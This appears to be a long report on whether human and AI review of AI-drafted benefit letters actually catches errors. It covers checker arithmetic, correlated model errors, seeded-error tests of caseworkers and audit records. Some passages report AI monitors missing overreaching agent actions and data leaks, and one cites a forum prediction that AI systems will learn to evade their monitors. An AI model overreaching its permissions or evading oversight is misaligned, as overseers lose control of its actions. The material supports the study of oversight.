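A checker that assists the reviewer lists possible faults beside each draft, and a caseworker still reads every draft. This may help the caseworker catch more faults, but it saves little time.

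An AI checker can select which drafts a caseworker reviews. Nuro, a self-driving technology company, built a prototype of this kind for its coding agent. According to Anthropic's customer story *Running auto mode in production*, a small model approved the routine actions, about 90 per cent of the total, and sent anything sensitive to a person.

An AI checker that replaces the human reviewer releases or blocks outputs on its own. A checker that only selects drafts for human review still replaces the reviewer for part of the work, because nobody reads the drafts it does not flag before they go out. An agency that says its caseworkers review "all flagged letters" should therefore also report how many letters went out unread.

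### What a checker adds to the calculation

Suppose the agency's checker flags 85 per cent of wrong drafts and 10 per cent of sound ones. Of the day's 20,000 drafts, 400 are wrong and 19,600 are sound:

wrong drafts flagged = 400 × 0.85 = 340

sound drafts flagged = 19,600 × 0.10 = 1,960

The checker sends 2,300 drafts to human reviewers, just within their limit of 2,400. The reviewers catch 272 of the 340 errors in those drafts, a detection rate of 0.8, and miss 68. Another 60 errors are in drafts the checker passed, so 128 go undetected, compared with 320 when reviewers hurried through every draft.

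Reviewers spend most of their time on sound drafts, because only about one flagged draft in seven is wrong. A checker with fewer false alarms would save much of that time. If it flagged 83 per cent of wrong drafts and 0.4 per cent of sound ones, reviewers would read about 410 drafts, and about 134 errors would go undetected. The agency would get almost the same result with less than a fifth of the reading.

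At ten times the volume, the tool produces 200,000 drafts a day, of which 4,000 are wrong. The original checker would flag 23,000 drafts, almost ten times as many as the reviewers can read.

| Arrangement | Drafts flagged | Wrong drafts people read | Errors caught | Errors that escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 drafts, original checker | 2,300 | 340 | 272 | 128 |
| 200,000 drafts, original checker, 2,400 flagged drafts read at random | 23,000 | 355 | 284 | 3,716 |
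| 200,000 drafts, perfect selector | 4,000 | 2,400 | 1,920 | 2,080 |
| 200,000 drafts, error rate of 0.2% and false alarms of 1% | 2,336 | 340 | 272 | 128 |

Even a selector that flagged every wrong draft and no sound ones would flag 1,600 more drafts than the agency's reviewers could read. To keep escaped errors at 128 with the same staff, both the drafting tool's error rate and the checker's false-alarm rate would have to fall to a tenth of their original levels. A more accurate drafting tool alone would not be enough, because the checker would still flag almost 20,000 sound letters a day.

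The agency could also have a model repair the flagged drafts. Suppose the repair corrects 90 per cent of the 3,400 wrong drafts that the checker flags and spoils 1 per cent of the 19,600 sound ones it also flags. Then 340 flagged errors remain, 196 new ones appear, and the 600 that the checker missed still go out. The total is 1,136, or 944 fewer than with a perfect selector and twenty reviewers. On these assumptions automatic repair prevents more errors than better selection, but no person reads any of the letters. The result also depends on the repairing model producing the right answer where the drafting model did not.

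### How well checkers agree with experts

Published figures for agreement between AI checkers and experts are often high, though they vary with the task. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* reports that checkers often showed moderate to strong agreement with experts. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) covers 49 studies and reports agreement of 0.82 to 0.93 for structured documentation and 0.47 to 0.71 for complex reasoning. These ranges are only a rough guide because the studies used different measures.

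AI checkers and experts show low agreement partly because experts disagree with one another, which makes it hard for a checker to match them. In one of the studies, a panel of models agreed with clinicians at 0.47 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while clinicians agreed with one another at 0.43. For the agency, this matters more when judging whether a letter is clear than when checking its deadline.

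A checker can also agree closely with experts and still be useless. If 2 per cent of outputs are wrong, a checker that passes everything agrees with a perfect expert 98 per cent of the time and finds no errors. A buyer should ask what share of wrong outputs the checker flags and, separately, what share of correct outputs it flags.

Omissions are the hardest kind of fault to see. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked three models to identify which chatbot answers to medical questions left out something important, using scoring guides that varied in detail. Clinicians had noted the harmful omissions in one set of 540 answers. For the other set, of 1,281 conversations, clinicians had written the criteria, but a model had applied them to the answers.

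The checkers' AUROC scores ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, where 0.5 is chance. Clinicians would still have had to read at least 90 per cent of all the answers to find 90 per cent of the incomplete ones. The checker in the worked example would need an AUROC of about 0.95, again assuming bell-shaped scores. At 0.66, a checker that flagged 10 per cent of sound letters would flag only about a quarter of the wrong ones. Reviewers would catch about 78 errors, roughly as many as when they skimmed everything.

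Better instructions did not solve this. When the researchers gave one model, Llama 3.3, more guidance and examples, the share of incomplete answers it flagged on the larger set rose from 27 to 68 per cent. But its AUROC barely changed, going from 0.65 to 0.64, so the model was mainly flagging more answers, both complete and incomplete.

Even when a checker and a clinician both judged an answer incomplete, their reasons fully matched in only 24.6 per cent of cases. In an example about exercise in pregnancy, the clinician noted a missing warning about weights that could drop on the abdomen, while the model flagged a missing warning about conditions such as pre-eclampsia. A caseworker who trusts the checker's list could likewise correct the listed fault and approve a letter that still has another.

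Omissions are hard to detect, and more capable models than these three were available by late 2026. A stronger model given the claimant's file might do much better on payment amounts and deadlines. The test is still good evidence that an agency cannot infer how well a checker detects omissions from how well it checks facts.

### Errors that models share

A checking model is most useful when it catches the errors the drafting model makes. If both models learned the same false rule about a deadline, the drafting model will write the wrong date and the checking model will approve it.

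Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistake. They analysed 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent by chance. In a second dataset, with 349 models and usually more options per question, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with about 13 per cent by chance.

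Models from the same company made more similar errors, as did models with the same underlying design. Using a checker from another supplier should therefore help, but it doesn't guarantee different errors, because more accurate models made more similar errors even when their makers and designs differed. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on more than 99 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

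The study also found that each model used as a judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same answer. Judges also underrated models more accurate than themselves. An agency that estimates its error rate from a checker's verdicts could therefore get a figure that is too low or too high, depending on which two models it pairs. Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating each pair against known answers.

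Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, examined whether judges favour models that resemble them. Their measure of similarity has this form:

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The correction matters because accurate models often agree simply by both being right. Two independent models that are each right on 90 per cent of questions will agree on at least 81 per cent. If two models with that accuracy agree on 90.5 per cent, their similarity is about 0.5. The full measure also counts different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to each answer.

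Nine models then graded free-text answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, the larger of two Qwen models marked the smaller one right on 71 per cent of questions and a Llama model right on 67 per cent, even though Llama had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51 per cent, against 41 per cent for the small Qwen model). Barring a model from judging its own text is therefore not enough to remove the bias.

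In a separate comparison of 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. They measured similarity on multiple-choice questions and did not establish what caused the correlation. A generated letter can be wrong in many more ways, so two models might make the same mistake less often when writing letters. Both papers predate the models an agency would buy in late 2026. The trend they found is a reason for a buyer to test for shared errors, but neither paper has a current figure to use in a calculation.

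Suppose half of the agency's 400 errors come from false beliefs that the checker largely shares, and the checker flags 30 per cent of these errors and 95 per cent of the rest. It then flags 250 errors instead of 340. Reviewers catch 200 of the 250, leaving 200 of the original 400 uncaught.

A second checker adds little if it misses the same drafts as the first. If two checkers each miss 15 per cent of the 400 errors, 60 get past both when they miss exactly the same ones, but only 9 do when their misses are independent. A second checker also adds false alarms when either one can send a draft to a person. Two independent checkers would flag about 4,100 drafts between them, but people can read only 2,400.

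Healthcare researchers have seldom tested for this problem. Of the 49 studies in the review by Li, Akhtar and colleagues, two tested whether a judge favoured its own output. Twenty-seven used only OpenAI's GPT models as judges, and 13 involved no human experts who could have caught a fault that both the generating model and the judge missed.

### How Anthropic replaced approval prompts

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published unusually detailed figures on replacing human approvals with an automated checker. Its coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask users before running most commands. In "auto mode", a classifier model decides instead whether to allow or block each action. All the figures below come from Anthropic, which sells the product.

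Anthropic's engineering account *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 per cent of permission prompts. In auto mode, a classifier checks the agent's commands against the user's messages, without seeing the agent's explanations, which might persuade it that a harmful command is justified. Withholding the explanations does not remove errors that the classifier and the agent share, and both run on Claude models.

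A fast filter first makes a yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. If it objects, the classifier examines the action again with more careful reasoning. Anthropic measured both stages:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overreaching actions missed (52 real actions) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
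| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The extra stage removed most of the false alarms but let more dangerous actions through. The 17 per cent comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9 and 30 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

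In August 2026 the company made auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer approval rate of 97 per cent and reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. In each session, the researchers replaced one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 143 of these commands, or 13.6 per cent, while the classifier blocked 937, or 89 per cent. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. This is direct evidence that detection falls as people approve more AI output, an effect that the smaller experiments described earlier did not measure.

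The figures also show that these particular testers would have added little to the classifier as a second line of defence. The classifier missed 116 commands, and the testers caught six of them, or about 5 per cent. A system that stopped a command whenever either flagged it would have caught 89.6 per cent instead of the classifier's 89.

These rates may not apply directly to other work. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than an engineer whose database is at risk. The material was also different. A command is short and needs only a yes or no, and the classifier has more than twenty rules about what to block, whereas a letter to a claimant contains many statements about one person's circumstances.

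Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic also found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3 per cent of manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. But users generally chose their own mode, and a model graded the harm, so part of the difference may come from who used which mode or from the grading. In a test with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, the classifier missed 12 per cent of deliberately difficult attacks before improvements and 7 per cent after.

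By contrast, when the agent asked users to approve a whole plan, they rejected 39 per cent of the plans. Some of those rejections probably reflected users' preferences, but they still suggest that people engage more with an occasional substantial decision than with dozens of small ones. For high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on, Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves.

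### Whether automated supervision is human oversight

Emre Kazim, co-founder of the AI governance company Holistic AI, argues that people should stop reviewing individual outputs and instead supervise the systems that do. In SiliconANGLE's *Human-in-the-loop has hit the wall. It’s time for AI to oversee AI* (2026), he proposes that an independent AI system monitor another. People would set the rules and thresholds, decide when the system must refer a case to a person, and answer for failures. His company has a commercial interest in this view, but the arithmetic of the 200,000 drafts supports his premise that human review of individual outputs does not scale.

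Some legal analysis also supports part of the case for using AI to check AI output. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that an overseer need not take part in every decision but must be able to intervene. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that oversight arranged in advance can be compatible with Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. It presents such oversight as a complement to intervention while the system runs, so a person must still be able to intervene.

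Automated supervision may be part of human oversight, but it is not human review. Where the law requires a person to examine an output, as it does for court filings, an AI checker cannot substitute for that person. If one model makes a benefits decision and another approves it, the decision would presumably still be solely automated under the GDPR.

Naito objects that a checker that can be wrong needs verification. If another model verifies it, that model needs verification too, and the chain ends with a human reviewer whose time is limited. Someone who approves outputs because an unverified checker passed them is certifying work that nobody has reviewed. It is also not enough for the checker to make fewer mistakes than people, because total errors can still rise with volume. In Naito's example, a review agency receives three times as many applications while better screening halves its error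 rate, and harmful approvals rise by half.

*AI Oversight, Liability Laundering, and the Risk Managers*, a post on a European Commission community forum, makes a harsher version of the argument. If similar models do the work, monitor it and help the regulator inspect it, each can confirm the others' mistakes. Everyone then has records of approval, but nobody has established whether the output was right. The post does not represent the Commission's position and offers no measurements, and its prediction that the systems doing the work will learn to evade their monitors is speculative. The research on correlated errors does support its concern about similar models.

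In another discussion on the forum, *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, contributors disagreed about how far automation could help. One expected automated systems to record whether a person could still have intervened and whether the legal conditions for oversight were met. Another replied that such a system can confirm that a review step took place, but cannot supply the reviewer's reasons if nobody recorded them.

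Caseworkers can test the AI checker as they would test triage, by reading a random sample of the letters it released. Naito's chain of verification can therefore end without a person reading everything. Sampling partly answers the question in NIST's workshops about how human annotation and AI checkers should work together, although no person considers the letters outside the sample.

People also have to make the judgments built into the checker's rules. At the flagging threshold in the worked example, 60 wrong letters a day go out unread. Officials exercise oversight if they choose that threshold after measuring the errors on each side of it, and can change it or stop the tool. If they accept the supplier's default, nobody at the agency has decided how many wrong letters it is willing to send.

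## Testing whether human review works

To set a limit on how many wrong letters it sends, an agency needs to know what share of errors its caseworkers would catch. The assumed rate was 80 per cent in most of the worked examples, but the doctors who edited AI-drafted replies caught only a third. The agency can measure its own rate by placing known errors, called seeded errors, among real drafts.

Other sectors already test their staff on cases with known answers. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from Apollo Research, gives two American examples. The Transportation Security Administration projects fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray images, and clinical laboratories must process samples without being told the known results. AI developers have let outsiders test their automated monitors with seeded faults, but Pistillo and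 colleagues knew of no published test of the people who review what those monitors flag.

### Running a seeded-error test

1. Define an error. For each type of letter, list the faults that reviewers must stop and grade them by harm. A wrong deadline belongs on the list, but a clumsy sentence does not unless it could mislead the claimant.
2. Create the errors. Copy faults that earlier random samples found, in roughly the same proportions, into otherwise correct drafts. Leave the claimant's file unchanged, so that a reviewer who opens it can discover the fault.
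3. Have experienced colleagues confirm that each seeded fault really is an error.
4. Mix the seeded drafts into the ordinary queue at a low rate, across all reviewers and times of day.
5. Tell caseworkers that tests take place, but not when, and make the seeded drafts look like any others.
6. Block their release. The software should hold every seeded draft even after a caseworker approves it, and send the claimant the correct letter instead. Somebody should test this block first.
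7. Count the errors that reviewers catch and, separately, the correct drafts that they reject or spoil.
8. Repeat the test when the volume, the model or the staffing changes.

The second step is harder than it looks. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers to test AI reviewers. The first errors were so basic that the models caught them immediately. Good errors also required deleting text, such as the sentence explaining how a study calculated its main measure. An agency that only alters dates and amounts would not learn whether its reviewers notice missing information.

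For the third step, an agency could copy the procedure in *Tampered ML* (2026). Human reviewers saw an original experiment design beside a version with a planted flaw and chose the sounder one. After choosing, they learned what the flaw was and judged whether it was fair and consequential. If two experienced caseworkers cannot tell which letter is better, the agency should not fault a colleague for approving the worse one.

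Seeded errors should be rare because reviewers may look harder when they expect more errors. *Counting the Bandages* found that an AI reviewer checked more when its instructions gave a higher error rate. If the agency adds five seeded drafts a day to the 2,400 that its twenty reviewers read, they will meet errors hardly more often, and the agency will have 100 results after twenty working days. Reviewing those 100 drafts takes five hours in total, though preparing them takes longer.

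To measure false alarms, the agency needs drafts it knows are correct. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested software on one clean copy of each paper and three copies with a few planted errors each, and counted the problems it reported in the clean copy. The agency could have an expert confirm that 300 drafts are correct and add them to the queue. If caseworkers reject none of them and introduce no errors, the false-alarm rate is probably below 1 per cent.

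The agency also has to decide where to insert the errors. Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring the share of seeded flaws that get past both the AI monitors and the people. The checker described earlier flags 85 per cent of wrong drafts. If reviewers catch 80 per cent of those they see, the checker and reviewers together should catch 68 of 100 errors inserted before the checker. But a worse checker with better reviewers could produce the same result. Errors inserted directly into the reviewers' queue show how the people perform on their own.

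### Reading the result

If caseworkers catch 80 of the 100 seeded errors, the 95 per cent confidence interval for their catch rate runs from about 71 to 87 per cent. At those rates, they would miss between 53 and 116 errors a day if they reviewed all 20,000 daily drafts, of which 400 are wrong. If they caught 16 of only 20 seeded errors, the interval would run from 58 to 92 per cent, which is too wide for most decisions.

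The total can hide a serious weakness. The 100 errors might consist of 40 wrong deadlines, 40 wrong amounts and 20 omissions, of which caseworkers catch 38, 36 and 6. They catch most of the wrong deadlines and amounts but only 30 per cent of the omissions. With only 20 omissions in the test, the true catch rate for them could be anywhere from 15 to 52 per cent, so the agency should seed more next time.

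The test is much less useful for ranking staff, because each of the twenty reviewers sees only five seeded errors a month. A reviewer who catches 80 per cent on average will catch three or fewer in more than one month out of four.

Even a careful test probably gives too favourable a result. Pistillo and colleagues point out that reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test, and the agency can only seed errors that somebody has thought of. It is safer to plan with the lower end of the interval.

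### Why common indicators mislead

Managers usually have cheaper figures at hand, such as the override rate. Suppose two agencies each review 20,000 drafts a day and both report an override rate of 0.4 per cent, with no false alarms:

| | Hurried reviewers | Careful reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of drafts that are wrong | 2% | 0.5% |
| Wrong drafts | 400 | 100 |
| Detection rate | 20% | 80% |
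| Drafts changed or rejected | 80 | 80 |
| Override rate | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Errors that escape | 320 | 20 |

The override rate is the error rate multiplied by the detection rate, so neither can be worked out from it alone. According to DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), a high override rate may come from a poor system, weak training or a confusing screen. If managers set a target for overrides, caseworkers can meet it by changing a few words in letters that needed no changes.

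Review time is informative when it is very short, because a caseworker who approves a letter in ten seconds has not compared it with the file. A long review time proves little. She may have been on the telephone with the letter open, and anyone who knows that managers track review times can wait before clicking. Average times are even less informative because they can hide very short reviews. If she spends 20 seconds on half her drafts and 5 minutes 40 seconds on the rest, her average is three minutes, which looks adequate. A record of whether she opened the claimant's file is better evidence, though she can open a file without reading it.

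Careful reviewers often produce long runs of approvals. A caseworker who reviews 120 drafts a day, 2 per cent of them wrong, and catches 80 per cent of the errors will reject nothing on about one day in seven. A hurried colleague who catches 20 per cent will reject nothing on about three days in five. So will the first caseworker if only 0.5 per cent of the drafts are wrong. If software warns managers about long runs, reviewers can end a run by rejecting a harmless draft.

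Independent double review seems more rigorous, but the rate of disagreement can mislead as badly as the override rate. Suppose two people separately review the same 3,000 drafts, of which 60 are wrong, and neither makes false alarms. The figures are rounded:

| | Each catches 80% | Each catches 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Errors both catch | 38 | 2 |
| Errors only one catches | 19 | 19 |
| Errors neither catches | 2 | 38 |

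The careful pair and the hurried pair each disagree about 19 drafts, but they differ in how often they catch the same errors. Of the errors one careful reviewer catches, the other also catches 80 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for the hurried pair. The agency can therefore estimate detection from double review without planting errors in the drafts, provided the two reviewers make independent mistakes. The estimate will be too high if both overlook the same omissions, if they confer, or if the second can see the first's decision.

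### Checklists and experiments

In May 2026 the European Data Protection Supervisor published its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, a self-assessment tool for EU institutions. One section covers any system whose decisions or recommendations may affect people. The other applies where operators supervise a system and can suspend it or disregard its decisions.

Several items deal directly with whether review works. EDPS asks whether the organisation:

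- has indicators for oversight, such as the error detection rate and override frequency, and reports them to management
- regularly injects anomalies and records how accurately and quickly operators respond, where this harms neither their performance nor the people affected
- sets a maximum workload for each shift and keeps operators free of other tasks during oversight
- periodically tests operators' decisions without the system's help
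- lets operators halt the whole system without fear of reprisal
- re-evaluates the oversight procedure whenever the system is updated.

The EDPS checklist is better than most because an organisation that takes it seriously will have to measure its detection rate. But EDPS states that the checklist is not a formal test of compliance, and it sets no workload figure or minimum detection rate. An agency whose caseworkers catch 20 per cent of errors could therefore truthfully report that it has an indicator.

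Sampling a fixed 10 per cent of decision logs, as in the example, wastes effort at high volume and gives weak evidence at low volume. The agency, with 20,000 drafts a day, would have to check 2,000 of them, which would take 100 hours at three minutes each. An office with 200 drafts a day would check only 20, too few to reveal much within a week.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares checklists with empirical tests. An auditor with a checklist can quickly confirm that a stop button exists or that staff have heard about automation bias, but may then assume that oversight works without testing it. In an empirical test, the people responsible for oversight monitor a system for a set period while researchers record whether they detect faulty outputs and intervene correctly. This gives much better evidence, but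 it takes money and expertise, and the result may not apply to another workplace. It is also unclear how often the test should be repeated.

Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with empirical tests, for instance by running a test when a checklist gives unclear results. For serious uses, waiting for an unclear result may be too late, because an agency can have flawless paperwork even when its reviewers are hurried. Testing also costs less where a review queue already exists, since the agency can seed errors into it without arranging a separate experiment. Small organisations may still struggle to prepare good test errors. The draft European standard prEN 18229-3 has a heading on testing for automation bias, which may eventually guide them.

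Some difficulties remain however much an organisation spends. Testing with seeded errors requires an agreed right answer, which exists for an appeal deadline but often not for questions of fairness. Langer and colleagues also warn that without concrete standards an organisation can justify almost any arrangement in hindsight. The agency should therefore write down the required detection rate before running the test.

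### Qualifying a system together with its reviewers

The outcome for claimants depends on the tool, the triage rules and the reviewers together, but a detection rate measures only the reviewers' performance. Chatrath and colleagues evaluate all three together in READY (Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment), the method mentioned earlier for choosing how much review a system needs.

The inputs are an AI agent, a type of work, representative cases with known answers, the review policies under consideration, a reliability target, and the costs. READY also needs the probability that a case sent to a person ends in the right result, which the organisation can measure or assume. When a policy sends finished work to a person if the agent's confidence is low, its reliability is:

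reliability = share released unread × accuracy of those cases + share reviewed × success rate of review

In the trial on clinical records, Chatrath and colleagues divided 750 cases at random into two halves. They used one half to choose each agent's confidence threshold, then froze the policy and tested it on the other. For Claude Sonnet 5, the policy released 70.4 per cent of the test cases unread, and about 83.7 per cent of those were right. It sent the other 29.6 per cent to people, with an assumed success rate of 90 per cent:

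0.704 × 0.837 + 0.296 × 0.9 ≈ 0.856

A policy qualifies only if the lower end of a one-sided 95 per cent confidence interval reaches the target, so it is unlikely to pass by luck. For Sonnet 5 that lower bound was 82.6 per cent, above the 76 per cent target. GLM-5.2 had an estimate of 76.2 per cent but failed because its lower bound was 72.5 per cent. A failed policy cannot be adjusted and tested again on the same cases.

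Fifteen of the 16 systems qualified at this target, one of them only by sending every case to a person. Chatrath and colleagues had chosen policies that beat the target by five percentage points in the first half, to allow for luck. Across the range of targets they tried, 95 per cent of policies qualified with this margin and 46 per cent without it. A supplier who tunes a review policy and reports its results on the same cases is therefore likely to promise too much.

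The main weakness is that nobody measured the 90 per cent accuracy assumed for cases reviewed by people. The statistical guarantee treats that figure as certain, although Chatrath and colleagues report how low it could fall before each policy failed. For Sonnet 5, the minimum is 67.7 per cent. That figure counts cases that were right before review, so it is not a detection rate. If Sonnet 5 was about as accurate on the test cases as on the first half, nearly half of the cases it sent to people were already right. Reviewers who spoiled none of these would have to correct roughly 40 per cent of the wrong ones for the policy to qualify, and about 80 per cent to reach 90 per cent accuracy. The doctors who caught a third of the faulty drafts would fall short. A seeded-error test could measure how accurate reviewed cases are.

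The target was also modest, since it allowed almost a quarter of verdicts to be wrong. With a target of 85 per cent, every system needed people to review more than 90 per cent of cases. An agency would need about 600 test letters with no errors to support a claim that 99.5 per cent of its letters are right. The trial covered one kind of work, and a qualification applies only to the agent, tools and mix of cases that produced it. The test must be rerun for a new model, but if only the estimate of reviewers' success changes, the policy can be recalculated without a new run.

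### What an auditor needs to see

A log of 20,000 approvals by named caseworkers shows that someone clicked to approve each case, but not whether anyone reviewed it. The UK data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), examined human review in automated recruitment. According to its *Meaningful human involvement*, most employers believed that their managers made the decisions, but the evidence indicated that in practice the tools did. In one case study, a manager reads the applications that software has marked green and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The manager formally makes each rejection, but the ICO treats the decisions on red applications as solely automated.

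An auditor should compare how reviewers handle different groups of outputs, because careful review of one group can hide neglect of another. Overload is also easy to miss from outside. Naito observes that overloaded reviewers keep approving submissions and reporting throughput as before, and may judge a submission by its sender's reputation instead of its content.

To judge whether review works, an auditor needs:

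- the draft as the reviewer saw it, the final version, and the versions of the model, checker and triage rules in use
- the source material available to the reviewer and whether the reviewer opened it
- who reviewed the draft, when, for how long, and how many others that person handled in the shift
- the reasons for each override, which ICO's *Human review*, part of its audit toolkit, also recommends logging
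- the outputs that nobody reviewed and the rule that released them
- the results of random samples and seeded tests, including the failures
- errors that came to light later, with their severity and date of discovery
- every decision to pause the tool or change a limit, and who made it.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) recommends linking defects found later to the kind of review each output received. If approved letters are wrong as often as unreviewed letters of the same type, the approvals have probably achieved little.

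An auditor can also question the reviewers. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposes this for AI laboratories, where staff would have to explain, without an AI system's help, work they had accepted. The laboratory would have to pause any release that depended on work nobody could explain. If people failed to understand a tenth of such work, auditing 22 randomly chosen pieces would have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one case. Nobody has yet shown that these audits improve review, but the agency could try a small version by asking a caseworker, an hour after she approved a letter, what she had compared it with. Her answers should not affect her appraisal, or she will prepare them in advance instead of admitting that she had no time to check.

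### When detection falls

The agency should decide in advance which result requires action, and a reasonable threshold is catching 70 or fewer of 100 seeded errors. If its caseworkers' true catch rate is 80 per cent, they will score that low only about one month in a hundred. If the rate has fallen to 60 per cent, they will almost always score that low.

Suppose the rate has indeed fallen to 60 per cent while caseworkers review all 20,000 drafts, so 160 errors escape each day instead of 80. The agency has four options:

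- Slow the output. At 10,000 drafts a day, 80 errors escape even if detection does not recover, and it may recover because reviewers have twice as long for each draft.
- Narrow the use. The 2,000 letters that state a deadline contain half of all errors, so withdrawing the tool from those letters also brings the number back to 80. Caseworkers would need about 500 hours a day to write them.
- Add reviewers. A second independent review of every draft would leave 64 errors if the two people's mistakes were unrelated, but it would double the reviewing hours. It would achieve much less if both lacked the same information.
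- Suspend the tool. This is the right choice if reviewers are missing errors that could cost someone their home, or if nobody can explain the fall.

The response to a drop in review performance should depend on its cause. A drop that appears only late in the shift suggests that shifts should be shorter, while one that began with a new model may call for returning to the old model.

How quickly people act on a problem matters as much as whether they notice it. Pistillo and colleagues cite an incident at OpenAI in which a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours before it was stopped. The agency should therefore rehearse a suspension and time it.

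The agency also needs another way to produce its letters while the tool is suspended. The ICO suggests agreeing in advance on a fallback and on how long it will be needed while developers repair the system. Writing 20,000 letters a day by hand, at fifteen minutes each, would take 5,000 hours, the work of more than 800 people. The agency could not suspend the tool for long without standard texts for the simple letters and a plan for delaying those that can wait.
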